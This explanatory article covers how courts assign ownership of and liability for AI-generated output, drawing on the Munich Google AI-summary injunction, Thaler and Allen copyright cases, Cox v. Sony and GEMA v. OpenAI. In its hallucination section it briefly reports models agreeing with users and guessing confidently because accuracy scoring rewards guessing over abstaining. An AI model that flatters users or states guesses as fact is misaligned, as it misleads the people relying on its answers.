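# How Law Assigns Responsibility for AI Outputs That No Human Authored

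## The question, the parties and the legal terms

The law of responsibility for artificial intelligence (AI) outputs concerns who owns, and who is liable for, the text, images, code and other content that an AI system generates and no person composed. Courts piece it together from copyright, defamation, product liability and contract law, which all predate the technology, rather than treating it as a separate branch of law.

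In January 2026 someone in Germany searched Google for the name of a Munich publishing house together with the German word for "scam". An AI-written summary above the search results described the firm as known for dubious business practices and connected it to companies with a bad reputation. The city's regional court found in LG München I (2026) that none of the linked pages made that connection. Nobody at Google had written the summary, the owners of the linked pages had not made the accusation, and the person searching had only asked a question, but the court treated the statement as Google's. Lawyers use the term attribution for treating a machine's output or action as that of a particular person or company.

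### Why machine-written text is a problem for the law

Most of the legal rules that bear on AI outputs developed when every sentence had a human author. Copyright protects what an author created and restrains whoever copies it. Defamation law covers false statements that damage a reputation, and liability depends on who communicated the statement and often on what that person knew. A contract needs parties who agreed, or at least behaved as though they did. Product liability, which holds makers responsible for dangerous goods, focuses on the product rather than anyone's state of mind, but parties dispute whether words are a product at all.

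The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of judges and lawyers that publishes statements on how English law applies to new technology, attributes the difficulty to autonomy, meaning that a system's output is unpredictable, its reasoning is opaque and its user has little control over the result. *AI and liability*, by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, quotes the taskforce as saying that English private law has "never previously needed to address the capability of autonomy" except in humans. Companies are a partial exception, since they also have no minds and cannot speak for themselves. But the law usually attributes words to a company through the employees and directors who speak for it, and no such person wrote the Munich summary.

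A large language model, the kind of system behind most machine-written text, generates sentences by sampling rather than by looking them up in a store of checked facts. It computes a probability for every word or word fragment that might come next, a program draws one at random, weighted by those probabilities, and the process repeats. The same question can therefore produce different answers. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked one model three times for Kalai's birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) then proved that such errors arise even if the training text contains no mistakes. Their proof uses the model to classify statements, counting a statement as valid if the model gives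 it a probability above a set threshold. On a test made half of valid statements and half of random errors, this method will misclassify some share. The model's own rate of false output is then at least about twice that share, less two corrections that are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and the model's probabilities fit its training text. The method rarely misclassifies spelling because spelling follows patterns, whereas a stranger's birthday has no pattern to learn. In a simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has had only its initial training on that text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

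Later training removes many of these errors but has side effects. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* describes one, a tendency to agree with the user. This tendency may explain why both summaries in the Munich case opened with "Ja", although the judgment does not address the cause. Scoring also rewards guessing, because developers mostly compare models by accuracy, which gives a wrong answer and "I don't know" the same zero. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple remedy on four leading models of the time, using 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered every question twice and abstained if its two answers disagreed. Every model gave fewer wrong answers but also fewer right ones, so the remedy looks bad on an ordinary leaderboard. This is awkward for a lawyer because nobody intends the particular falsehood or could have predicted it, yet the developer can predict that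 there will be some and can influence how often the model abstains.

Search summaries are supposed to do better, because the model works from web pages it has just retrieved. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, collected 7,583 of Google's summaries in March and April 2026 and split them into 98,020 single claims. A language model compared each claim with the cited pages, and human annotators agreed with it on 98 of 100 sampled verdicts. The model found no adequate support for 11.0% of the claims, though an unsupported claim can still be true. The retrieved pages did not address 7.0% of the claims, but the researchers had left out social media and video pages, which the summaries cite often. The pages contradicted another 2.7%. More than two billion people see these summaries, so even 2.7% means a great many false statements. Readers will not catch most of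 them, because people rarely check a summary against its sources, according to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026).

### The chain of parties

Up to three parties can be involved in producing an output. The developer builds or trains the model. The deployer puts it to use toward others, as a bank does when it places a chatbot on its website. The user types the prompt. Suppose the bank rents its model from a technology company and the chatbot quotes a customer the wrong interest rate. The technology company never saw the question, the bank did not write the answer, and the customer only asked a question, so each can plausibly blame someone else. The user is not always innocent, since a person who prompts a chatbot for lies about a neighbor and then posts them has done something that neither company did.

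One company can fill two of these roles. Google's summaries run on a custom version of its own model, Gemini, as Xu and colleagues note, so Google is both developer and deployer. This made the task easier for the court in LG München I, which reasoned that Google had introduced the AI, offers it to the public, and alone has influence over its algorithms. A business that rents another company's model doesn't quite fit that description. It can choose the model, write its instructions and switch it off, but it cannot retrain it. Cases differ on how much control is enough for attribution.

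The claimant cannot sue the AI system itself, because it is neither a human being nor a legal person such as a company, which can own property, sign contracts and be sued. The system also owns nothing, so a judgment against it would pay nobody. Legal Cheek's *Should AI be given legal personhood?* (2025) reports that the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales and recommends reforms, has warned of "liability gaps" in which no human or legal person is liable for what an AI system did.

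The Law Commission's discussion paper *AI and the Law* (2025) mentions legal personality for AI systems as a "potentially radical option" but proposes no specific reform. In the United States, Idaho, North Dakota and Utah enacted laws denying AI legal personhood between 2022 and 2024, and Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), which criticizes such laws as premature. For now, losses caused by AI outputs fall on the developer, the deployer or the user, or stay with whoever suffered them.

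### Rights in an output and liability for it

Who holds rights in an output and who is liable for it are separate questions. With human writing, the answer to both is usually the same person, as when a novelist owns a novel and can be sued if it libels someone. The answers can differ when a machine does the writing. Courts decide copyright by looking for a person's creative choices, because copyright is meant to reward creation. Liability shifts a loss, so there they consider who caused it, who could have prevented it and sometimes who was to blame. A picture may have no owner because no human made the relevant choices, and still infringe the copyright in an older picture.

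The term "authorship" can be confusing here. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* sums up the Munich court's view of the summary as "authorship rather than retrieval". In that sense, authorship means that Google must answer for the words, not that it holds a copyright in them. The publishers' claim did not depend on whether it did.

### Four kinds of liability

Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care. If a shopkeeper mops the floor without putting out a sign and a customer slips and breaks her wrist, the customer must show that the shopkeeper owed her a duty of care, breached it and so caused the injury. When an AI system produces a false statement, the court examines the choices people made beforehand, such as how the developer tested the model, what warning the deployer gave and how quickly anyone responded to complaints.

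Strict liability requires no proof of carelessness or intent. If a lemonade bottle bursts because of a flaw in the glass, the bottler must pay for the injury even if its inspections were as good as any in the trade. The claimant still has to prove the flaw, the injury and the link between them. The Munich publishers did not have to prove fault either, but they wanted an order to stop, not money. LG München I explains that in German law such an order depends on who caused the interference, whether or not that person was to blame.

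Vicarious liability makes one party liable for another's wrong. If a delivery driver dents a parked car on her rounds, her employer pays for the damage even though the employer did nothing wrong. The doctrine requires somebody to have committed a wrong, and an AI system that is not a legal person cannot commit one. To apply the doctrine to an AI system's output, a court would have to extend it by analogy or find a human employee at fault.

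Secondary liability, which matters here mainly in copyright, applies to those who help, induce or profit from another's infringement. The owner of a street market who knows that one stall sells pirated films, and takes a cut of the sales, may be liable along with the seller. Secondary liability too requires a direct infringer. The developer may therefore be secondarily liable for the user's copying if the user who typed the prompt counts as the copier, but not if nobody does.

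### How much a ruling proves

Few disputes over AI outputs have reached a final judgment, and news reports use "ruling" for decisions of very different weight. In the United States, a defendant can ask the court at the outset to dismiss the claim. At this pleading stage, the judge assumes that the claimant's facts are true and decides only whether the case may go on. A refusal to dismiss therefore shows that the legal theory is arguable, but does not establish what the company or its system did. A dismissal can be more informative about the law, because the claim has failed even with the claimant's facts assumed true, though sometimes the only defect is a gap in the complaint that the claimant can fix.

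The Munich decision is an interim injunction, a provisional order that a court makes without a full trial. The publishers had to make their facts credible, a lower standard than full proof. Emails with copies of the summaries attached helped to persuade the judges that Google had displayed them. The judges also accepted a sworn statement that there was no link with the disreputable companies, because Google offered nothing specific against it. A full trial could reach different findings on those facts. The legal reasoning does not depend on the lower standard of proof, so other courts can judge it on its merits. Google said it would appeal, according to *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026).

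A first-instance judgment, the decision of a trial court after it has heard the case, settles the dispute between the parties, but other courts need not follow it. An American federal trial judge may disagree with another judge on the same court. Agreement among several such courts is better evidence of how the law stands, and Vetrugno sees "convergence" between the Munich decision and decisions from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. That word may be a little strong, because the courts applied different statutes, Frankfurt accepted liability only in principle, and Hamm allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court. The law firm Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) presents the Munich decision and one that a Berlin court issued days later as illustrations of an emerging debate.

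Appellate rulings carry more weight. In common-law countries they bind lower courts, but only within the appellate court's territory. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, for example, binds trial judges in California but not in New York. German courts are generally not formally bound by the Federal Court of Justice's rulings in new cases, but they seldom depart from them without explaining why. The Munich judges spent a good part of their decision explaining why two earlier Federal Court of Justice rulings, one on search suggestions and one on search results, did not cover AI summaries.

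A settlement is an agreement between the parties to end the case, usually with no admission of fault and often on secret terms. It doesn't decide any point of law. A company may pay because it expects to lose, but it may also pay to save legal costs or to keep its internal documents out of court.

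## Who owns a work with no human author

In May 2019, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler asked the US Copyright Office to register a picture titled "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". His application listed the "Creativity Machine", an AI system he had built, as the author and Thaler only as the owner. It described the picture as "Created autonomously by machine". The Office refused under the human authorship requirement, the rule that only works created by a human can be copyrighted.

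Thaler twice confirmed to the Office that the picture lacked "traditional human authorship", whereas most people who make a picture with AI would name themselves as its author. As a result, the courts only had to decide whether a machine can be an author, but Thaler could not later argue that he was the author himself.

### Thaler v. Perlmutter

The Copyright Act of 1976 does not define "author", so in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. examined what the Act's other provisions imply about authors. Copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and a machine does not live or die. When an author dies, the surviving spouse, children or grandchildren take over the right to cancel earlier transfers of the copyright, and a machine has no family. Anyone who transfers a copyright must sign a document, which a machine cannot do with legal effect.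 The copyright also belongs to the author from the moment of creation, so the author must be able to own property. Where the Act mentions machines, it treats them as tools that have owners and need repairs.

None of these provisions settles the matter alone. Writers without children are still authors, and the court pointed out that married women in the nineteenth century could be authors even when the law barred them from owning copyrights. The judges relied on the Act as a whole and on its history. The Copyright Office had put the human authorship requirement into its manual in 1973, and a commission that Congress set up the next year concluded that a computer is an "inert instrument" that does only what a person directs it to do. That is a poor description of a modern image generator, but this is a stronger criticism of the commission's reasoning than of the judgment, because the court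 was asking what Congress meant by "author" in 1976.

Thaler's best textual argument concerned companies. If an employee creates something on the job, the Act treats the employer as the author of this "work made for hire", so a company can be an author without a mind or a lifespan. The Artificial Inventor Project, which runs Thaler's litigation, argues that the law has accepted non-human authors for more than a century. Thaler also claimed to be the Creativity Machine's employer. The judges answered that under the Act the employer is only "considered the author". In their reading, a human employee creates the work and authorship passes immediately to the employer, so there must be human authorship to pass. The Office had rejected the employment claim because Thaler and the machine had no contract.

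Thaler did not claim to be the author himself until he went to court, where he argued that he had built the machine and given it instructions. The trial judge held that he had waived this argument (lost the right to raise it) by not making it to the Office. Thaler's opening brief on appeal answered that finding in a single sentence, and the D.C. Circuit declined to consider the argument.

AEI's *Another Courtroom Loss for AI Creations as Automatoners Prevail Again* (2025) criticizes the trial court for assuming that only humans can truly create. The criticism is weaker against the appeal judgment, which does not depend on that assumption. The appeal judges accepted that people might one day build creative machines that respond to economic incentives, and left such machines for Congress and the Office to deal with.

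The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on March 2, 2026, as IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026) reports. Its refusal is not a ruling on who was right. The D.C. Circuit's decision still binds federal trial judges in Washington, and two other federal appeals courts had already reached similar conclusions about works made by nature and animals. No court has yet decided whether the Constitution requires a human author. If it does, Congress could not extend copyright to machine authors by an ordinary statute. The refusal also leaves open whether a person who builds or prompts an AI system is the author of its output.

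### How much human input is enough

After receiving more than 10,000 public comments, the U.S. Copyright Office gave its answer in *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published that January. IPWatchdog's *Part Two* (2025) quotes the central finding that "prompts alone do not provide sufficient human control" to make the user an author. Copyright protects the way someone expresses an idea but not the idea itself, so anyone may paint a cat in a robe, and each painter holds the copyright only in their own painting. In the Office's view, a person who types a request for such a picture supplies the idea, and the system produces the expression.

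The Office demonstrated this with an AI-generated picture of a cat in a robe. The Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report* lists features of the picture that the prompt did not specify, including the cat's breed, size, pose and expression, and the presence of a human hand. The Office did not accept that repeatedly revising the prompt changes its conclusion. But it based this conclusion on "current generally available technology", so a tool that followed instructions more exactly could lead to a different one.

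People can still own parts of an AI-assisted work. An artist who feeds a drawing into the system keeps the copyright in whatever parts of the drawing remain perceptible in the output. Someone who edits an output creatively can own the edits, and someone who selects and arranges outputs can own the arrangement. In 2023, for example, the U.S. Copyright Office registered the text and arrangement of the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* but not its individual AI-generated images. Other people may therefore copy a single image from the book, but not the whole book.

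Jason Allen is asking a federal court in Colorado to reject the U.S. Copyright Office's view of prompts. Allen made the picture "Théâtre D'opéra Spatial" with the image generator Midjourney. According to the Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), Allen entered prompts at least 624 times. Midjourney returned four candidate images each time, and Allen chose one and asked for variations on it. Allen then corrected flaws in the final choice with the editing program Photoshop and enlarged it with other software. Allen's application to register the picture did not mention AI, and the Office found out only because the picture had drawn national press coverage. An examiner offered to register Allen's own changes if Allen disclaimed the part Midjourney generated, but Allen refused and sued.

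The Office compares Allen to a customer who commissions a work. It cites a case in which a woman told programmers what software her company needed, and the court held that this did not make her an author of the code. A person can be an author without doing the physical work, as when a man assembled maps and gave a printer detailed directions for combining them, but that printer only followed the directions. The Office argues that Midjourney does much more, because most of the picture's details come from its training data and the random visual noise it starts each image with.

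Allen replies that he chose the genre, tone, colors, style and degree of realism, and that copyright requires only a little creativity. IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025) reports that he also objects that the Office is judging the picture by how he made it, an approach he says the Supreme Court has rejected. His 624 attempts show persistence and taste, but they also suggest that the prompts did not determine the picture. Allen would have a stronger case if he had shown the Office the prompts, so that it could compare them with the picture, but he gave it only a general description.

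The parties finished their written arguments in early 2026. As of August 31, 2026, the Artificial Inventor Project's page *Allen v Perlmutter* listed their filings but no decision. Even a win for Allen may not settle much. In reviewing the agency's decision, the judge will interpret the Copyright Act independently but defer to the Copyright Office's findings of fact. The Office says its refusal merely applied settled law to the facts, which would entitle it to deference. If the judge instead finds that the Office applied a blanket rule against AI, the remedy could be a new examination of Allen's application rather than a copyright.

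Ankit Sahni filed a similar suit in California on May 8, 2026. He had taken a photograph of a sunset and used an AI painting app to render it in the style of Van Gogh's "Starry Night". IP & Media Law Updates suggests that these facts may be stronger than Allen's, because the human-made photograph is visible in the result, but it also raises the question of what exactly Sahni would have to disclaim. He might have to disclaim the brushwork, because he chose only the style, which is an idea, and the app determined how to apply it to each part of the photograph.

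### Laws that find a human owner

Section 9(3) of the UK's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 covers works that a computer generates "in circumstances such that there is no human author". It treats the person who undertook "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" as the author. Copyright in such works lasts 50 years from the end of the year of creation, so the term does not depend on anyone's death. This avoids one of the difficulties that the D.C. Circuit found in the American statute.

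The section does not say who makes the necessary arrangements. RPC's *UK Government's report on copyright and AI* says that with generative AI it will usually be the person who enters the prompts. The developer could argue that building and training the model was the more necessary arrangement. The High Court accepted a similar argument in *Nova Productions v Mazooma Games* (2006), which concerned a video game that drew its images as the player moved. It held that the programmer had made the arrangements, because the player had contributed nothing artistic. A person who writes a detailed prompt contributes more than that player did, so the case does not settle the question for generative AI.

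A second difficulty with section 9(3) is that a work must be original to attract copyright, and British courts now look for originality in the author's own creative choices. It is hard to see how a work could pass that test if, by definition, no human made any such choices.

The UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*, published on March 18, 2026, says that ministers would prefer to remove this protection but will keep it under review for now. Section 9(3) therefore remains in force. The commentary *UK Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence published* predicts that any repeal would end protection for purely AI-generated works but leave room for AI-assisted ones. That would bring the United Kingdom close to the American position, and British courts would have to decide how much AI assistance a work can involve and still be protected.

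Chinese courts have found human owners without a special statute. In *Li v. Liu* (2023), Li had used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make a picture of a young woman, changing the prompts and settings until the result was satisfactory. A blogger used the picture to illustrate a poem and removed the watermark that identified Li. The Beijing Internet Court ruled for Li and ordered the blogger to apologize and pay 500 yuan (about $70) in damages. It reasoned that Li's selection, arrangement and adjustment of the prompts and settings showed intellectual effort and personal judgment. The court did not consider the model's developers to be the authors, because they had not decided what the picture would show. In a similar case, the US Copyright Office would treat Li's prompts as ideas, which copyright does not protect.

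Later Chinese claimants have lost for lack of proof. A court in Zhangjiagang refused to protect Midjourney pictures of butterfly-shaped children's chairs because the designer had no original records of the choices that shaped them. In 2025 the Beijing Internet Court rejected a claimant who had kept no record of making a picture and offered only a reconstruction. These decisions are consistent with *Li v. Liu*, because a user can still be the author but must provide evidence of what they did. In the United States, an applicant who had only written prompts would fail even with complete records.

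### Incentives, control and ease of use

The Artificial Inventor Project makes the main economic argument for giving every output an owner, which is that protection would encourage people to develop creative AI systems, use them and pay to distribute what they produce. The D.C. Circuit replied that machines do not respond to incentives, and that people can still own what they make with AI's help. The first reply slightly misses the point, because the argument was about incentives for people. The second is better, but it doesn't help someone whose system produces work on its own.

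The British experience is some evidence against the investment argument. After more than three decades of section 9(3), the government found minimal evidence that anyone actively uses the protection or that it affects creativity, according to SCL's *UK government issues report on AI and copyright*. The United States and China have no specific provision of this kind, yet both attract much more AI investment than the United Kingdom. This does not prove that protection is useless, since investment depends on many other things and computers produced few works without a human author before the 2020s. But copyright restricts what everyone else may do, so those who want more of it should have to show a benefit, which is harder when a new picture costs almost nothing to generate.

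The disagreement about control is partly about photography. In 1884 the Supreme Court upheld the copyright in a portrait of Oscar Wilde because the photographer had posed Wilde and arranged the costume and light. Allen argues that photographers get copyright even when chance affects the picture, and that the Office demands a precision from AI users that it has never demanded from photographers. A street photographer may not notice half of what is in the frame, but still chooses where to stand and when to press the shutter, and the camera records what is there. An AI system instead generates the scene from the user's prompt. This difference supports the Office's position when a user types one sentence and accepts the first result. It is less convincing when the user has spent days directing small changes to particular parts of an image, and the courts have not yet decided how much direction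 is enough for copyright.

Each rule is also hard to apply in some cases. The American rule is easy to apply when a work is almost entirely human or almost entirely machine-made, and the Office says it has registered thousands of works whose creators used AI. For works in between, someone has to separate the human contribution from the rest. The Motion Picture Association, which represents the large film studios, has complained that the Office's broad definition of generative AI could cover tools that studios have long used. The Office also depends on applicants to disclose what they did, and many pictures will not attract the publicity that revealed Allen's use of AI. Section 9(3) avoids measuring creativity but may cause a dispute between the user and the developer. The Chinese approach favors people who keep good records, which is practical for a design studio but hard on an amateur who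 did the same creative work and saved only the picture.

For most commercial users, the difference between these rules is smaller than it looks. A studio that edits and combines outputs will own some copyright under any of them, and according to Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, the American requirement is likely to have little practical effect. The requirement matters more to a business that sells unedited outputs, which cannot use copyright to stop a competitor from reselling them.

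### No owner, but someone liable

A business can be liable for AI output it sells or publishes even if it holds no copyright in that output. Suppose a furniture shop runs an advertisement made entirely by AI, and the caption falsely accuses a rival of fraud. In the United States, the rival may reprint the picture, because nobody owns it, and may also sue the shop over the caption. If the picture reproduces someone else's protected photograph, the photographer may have a claim too, although a court would still have to decide who made the infringing copy.

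Anyone who claims to own an output therefore takes a risk. Allen has good reason to stress how closely he directed Midjourney, but if the picture turned out to resemble another artist's work, that artist could use the same account to argue that Allen caused the resemblance. A user who disclaims authorship gives up the copyright but gains little protection, because a court can still hold them responsible for publishing the output or failing to check it.

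## Who made the infringing copy

A user types "Chewbacca, screenshot from movie" into Midjourney, which returns a picture of the Star Wars character. *Lawsuit filed by Disney & Universal against Midjourney* (Radel-Cormann, 2025) takes this prompt from the complaint the studios filed in California in June 2025. If the picture is too close to the protected character, it is an unauthorized copy, and the courts have to decide whether it was made by the user who asked for it or the company whose model produced it.

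In the United States, a company's liability depends heavily on who made the copy. Direct copyright infringement carries strict liability, and a willful infringer can owe up to $150,000 per work. A company that only helped someone else copy is much harder to sue, especially since a Supreme Court decision in March 2026.

### The volitional conduct test

American courts developed the volitional conduct requirement for cases where machines copy automatically. Under this requirement, only someone whose act caused the copy can be a direct infringer. Despite its name, the requirement concerns causation rather than intention, so someone who photocopies a novel believing its copyright has expired still infringes.

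The test comes from *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995). A critic of the Church of Scientology had posted its founder's writings to an online discussion group. Netcom, which connected the critic's bulletin board to the internet, automatically stored and forwarded the posts. A federal court in California held that Netcom did not directly infringe, because direct infringement requires "some element of volition or causation" that automatic copying lacked. Otherwise, the judge reasoned, every server that passed the message along would be liable too.

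The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, applied this idea to a recording service in *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), usually called Cablevision. Cablevision let customers record television programs on its servers instead of on a box at home. The court held that the customer who pressed the record button made the copy, like someone using a self-service photocopier. Asking a shop employee to do the copying would be different, because the employee then decides to operate the machine. The court also noted that Cablevision chose the channels but not the programs, so it had less control than a video-on-demand service that picks each title. It left open whether a company could contribute so much to a copy that it would be directly liable even though someone else made it.

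*American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014) limits a company's ability to avoid liability by showing that the customer operated the equipment. Aereo assigned each subscriber a tiny antenna that picked up broadcast television, and the equipment did nothing until the subscriber chose a program. The Supreme Court nevertheless held that Aereo itself performed the programs publicly, because its service closely resembled the cable systems that Congress had brought under the Copyright Act in 1976. Three dissenting justices would have applied the volitional conduct test and cleared Aereo of direct infringement.

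Aereo concerned public performance rather than copying, and the majority did not reject the test. The Ninth Circuit, whose decisions bind the judges in the California cases, has continued to use it. The court looks for evidence that the company exercised control beyond the general operation of its system, selected the material, or instigated the copying.

### When the model supplies the content

Generative AI differs from these older services in where the copied material comes from. The Scientology critic supplied the text that Netcom's servers stored, and Cablevision's customers recorded programs that a channel was already sending out. When a person types "Chewbacca", the model supplies the face and fur, which it learned in training.

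A developer can reply that the user chose the character and the system responded automatically. According to Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation*, Midjourney says it cannot actively police its tens of millions of users and relies on notices from copyright owners. Holding the user responsible is reasonable when the user names a particular work. It is less convincing when someone asks for a generic space hero and receives a famous one, since that user did not choose the character and may not have wanted it.

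The studios can compare the developer to a video-on-demand service, because the developer chose the training data. The comparison is imperfect because an on-demand service intends to deliver every title in its catalog, while a model reproduces only some of the works it was trained on, and the developer may not know which ones. But the developer, unlike the user, can remove duplicates from the training data and block outputs that match known works.

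The U.S. Copyright Office's view is that the user who writes a prompt supplies the idea and the system supplies the expression. This helps the studios somewhat, because it suggests that the protected part of the picture did not come from the user. But it does not settle who copied that part, because a person can copy without being an author, as anyone using a photocopier does.

Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) describes an early ruling on AI video. In May 2026, a federal judge refused to dismiss the studios' claims against the operator of Hailuo AI, a Chinese service that generates images and short videos. The studios alleged that its outputs often contained costumes, accessories and backgrounds "beyond what was specified in the prompt". The judge found that samples generated by the studios' lawyers plausibly showed that Hailuo readily produces infringing images.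 The decision is weak authority on whether the user or the company causes the copy, because it came at the pleading stage and the defendants had argued mainly about jurisdiction, ownership of the characters and the general adequacy of the infringement claims.

A claim against the user is easier to make when a business uses a generator to get a substitute for a particular image. The film company Alcon alleges that Tesla asked to use imagery from *Blade Runner 2049* at a promotional event, was refused, and had an AI image generator make a similar picture. Loeb & Loeb's *Alcon Entertainment, LLC v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) reports that the court refused to dismiss the direct infringement claim against Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk. Displaying such a picture may itself infringe, even if a court decides that the developer made the first copy. The question of whose act counts also arises when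 AI software acts on a website for a customer, as in Amazon's suit against Perplexity.

### What contributory liability requires after Cox

If the user made the copy, the developer can only be secondarily liable. American copyright law has two kinds of secondary liability. Contributory liability applies to a company that intends its service to be used for infringement. Vicarious liability applies to a company that profits directly from the infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer.

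The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) narrowed the first kind. Cox is an internet provider with about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a company working for the record labels sent it 163,148 notices that subscribers' connections had been used for infringement. Cox sent warnings and suspended accounts, but it terminated only 32 subscribers for infringement, compared with hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury awarded the labels $1 billion.

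The Court held that Cox was not contributorily liable. A copyright owner must show that the provider intended its service to be used for infringement, and can do so in only two ways. One is to show that the provider induced infringement by actively encouraging it through specific acts, as the file-sharing companies in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005) did when they marketed their software as a tool for copying music and films. The other is to show that the service is tailored to infringement, meaning it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. The Court found in 1984 that Sony's Betamax video recorder did have such a use, because people could lawfully record a program to watch later. Knowing that some customers infringe is not enough to show intent, and neither is failing to stop them.

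Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to limiting liability to these two routes. She thought earlier decisions had left room for others, such as aiding and abetting. She pointed out that under the majority's rule, a provider could sell a connection without liability to a customer who says his last provider cut him off for piracy.

A general-purpose chatbot has many lawful uses, so a copyright owner bringing a contributory claim will usually need evidence of inducement. An internet provider cannot see or control what its customers do, whereas an AI developer's own system receives the prompt and generates the answer. This difference helps a direct or vicarious claim more than a contributory one, because although the majority in Cox mentioned the provider's limited knowledge and control, its rule would apply even to a provider that knew everything.

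Ochoa's *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* says the majority seemingly rejected the older standard of knowledge plus material contribution. The New York Times and other news publishers suing OpenAI drew the same conclusion and agreed to give up their claims that it had materially contributed to infringement by ChatGPT's users. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein denies News Plaintiffs leave to add new contributory infringement claim* (2026) reports that the judge dismissed those claims with prejudice, so the publishers cannot bring them again. He also refused to let the Times and the Daily News add new contributory theories against Microsoft, because they had not shown good cause for amending their complaints so late.

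Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) reports that a judge first dismissed the secondary claims in the music publishers' case against the AI developer Anthropic. The publishers had alleged only that unidentified users might ask Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, for lyrics, which did not show that any user had infringed. The amended claims survived later that year because, according to Loeb & Loeb's report on the second ruling, the publishers had plausibly alleged that Anthropic knowingly allowed Claude to output lyrics and benefited financially. After the Supreme Court's decision in *Cox*, that allegation of knowledge would no longer be enough for contributory liability.

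The allegation of profit may still matter, because the Supreme Court's decision in Cox did not address vicarious liability. The appeals court had rejected that claim, finding that Cox did not profit directly from its subscribers' infringement, and the Supreme Court declined to review that ruling. An AI developer has more ability to supervise than an internet provider, but the copyright owner must still show that the developer profited directly from the infringement. Subscription fees are weak evidence of this if users would have paid them anyway for help with their emails, and stronger evidence if users subscribed to make pictures of Disney characters.

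Plaintiffs can also still argue inducement. MiniMax advertised its Hailuo service with AI-generated pictures of the studios' characters and called it a "Hollywood studio in your pocket". Two months after Cox, the judge held that this targeted advertising was enough to plead contributory liability.

### Midjourney's motion

In July 2026 Midjourney relied on Cox in asking the court to reject the contributory infringement claim by Disney, Universal and Warner. It moved for partial judgment on the pleadings, which asks a judge to decide part of a case from the parties' written claims and answers, without weighing evidence. Midjourney argued that some users' misuse of its service could not make it liable and that the studios had not alleged that it affirmatively encouraged infringement, according to MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026).

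The studios replied in August that their complaints were full of allegations of intent and that the motion did not address vicarious liability, according to MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026). Midjourney answered two weeks later that the studios were relying on unreasonable inferences and the conduct of third parties. The judge must decide whether the complaints describe encouragement by Midjourney itself, comparable to MiniMax's advertisements.

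The motion appears to be undecided. A win for Midjourney would end only the contributory claim, so the studios could still argue that the company made the copies itself. The parties are exchanging evidence in the meantime, and on September 29 a magistrate judge approved an agreed procedure that requires Midjourney to copy all the images and videos used to train versions 4 through 8 of its models into storage controlled by the studios' lawyers, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026). That material could help the studios show that Midjourney selected pictures of their characters, which is relevant to the volitional conduct test.

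### The Munich control test

The Munich court that held Google responsible for its search summary had already decided a copyright case about chatbot answers. In LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*, decided on November 11, 2025, GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters, composers and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine German songs. The songs included Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Rolf Zuckowski's children's Christmas song "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei".

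GEMA's lawyers had asked ChatGPT for the lyrics of each song by title, then for the chorus and the first and second verses. ChatGPT answered without searching the web, so the words came from the model. ChatGPT changed and added some words, but CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* reports that the court still found the lyrics recognizable.

The court asked who had *Tatherrschaft*, or control over the act, and found that OpenAI did, because it had chosen the training data, designed the models' architecture and trained the models, which largely determined the content of the answers. Meese (2025) notes in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* that control can pass to a user who provokes an output. The court held that simple prompts like GEMA's do not do this.

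The lawyers also ran tests with custom versions of ChatGPT whose instructions described it as an expert that knew all song lyrics and could reproduce them correctly and completely. The court still found OpenAI in control, so it seems that a user can encourage accuracy without provoking the output.

The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics, both inside its models and in ChatGPT's answers, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. OpenAI must also disclose how far it used the lyrics and what it earned from them, and compensate GEMA for its losses, though the court did not set an amount. The court rejected a separate claim that ChatGPT's garbled versions of the lyrics violated the songwriters' personality rights. GEMA can enforce the two injunctions before the judgment is final if it provides security of €200,000 for each.

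OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026). The appeal was still pending in August 2026, when Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) described GEMA's second victory before the same chamber.

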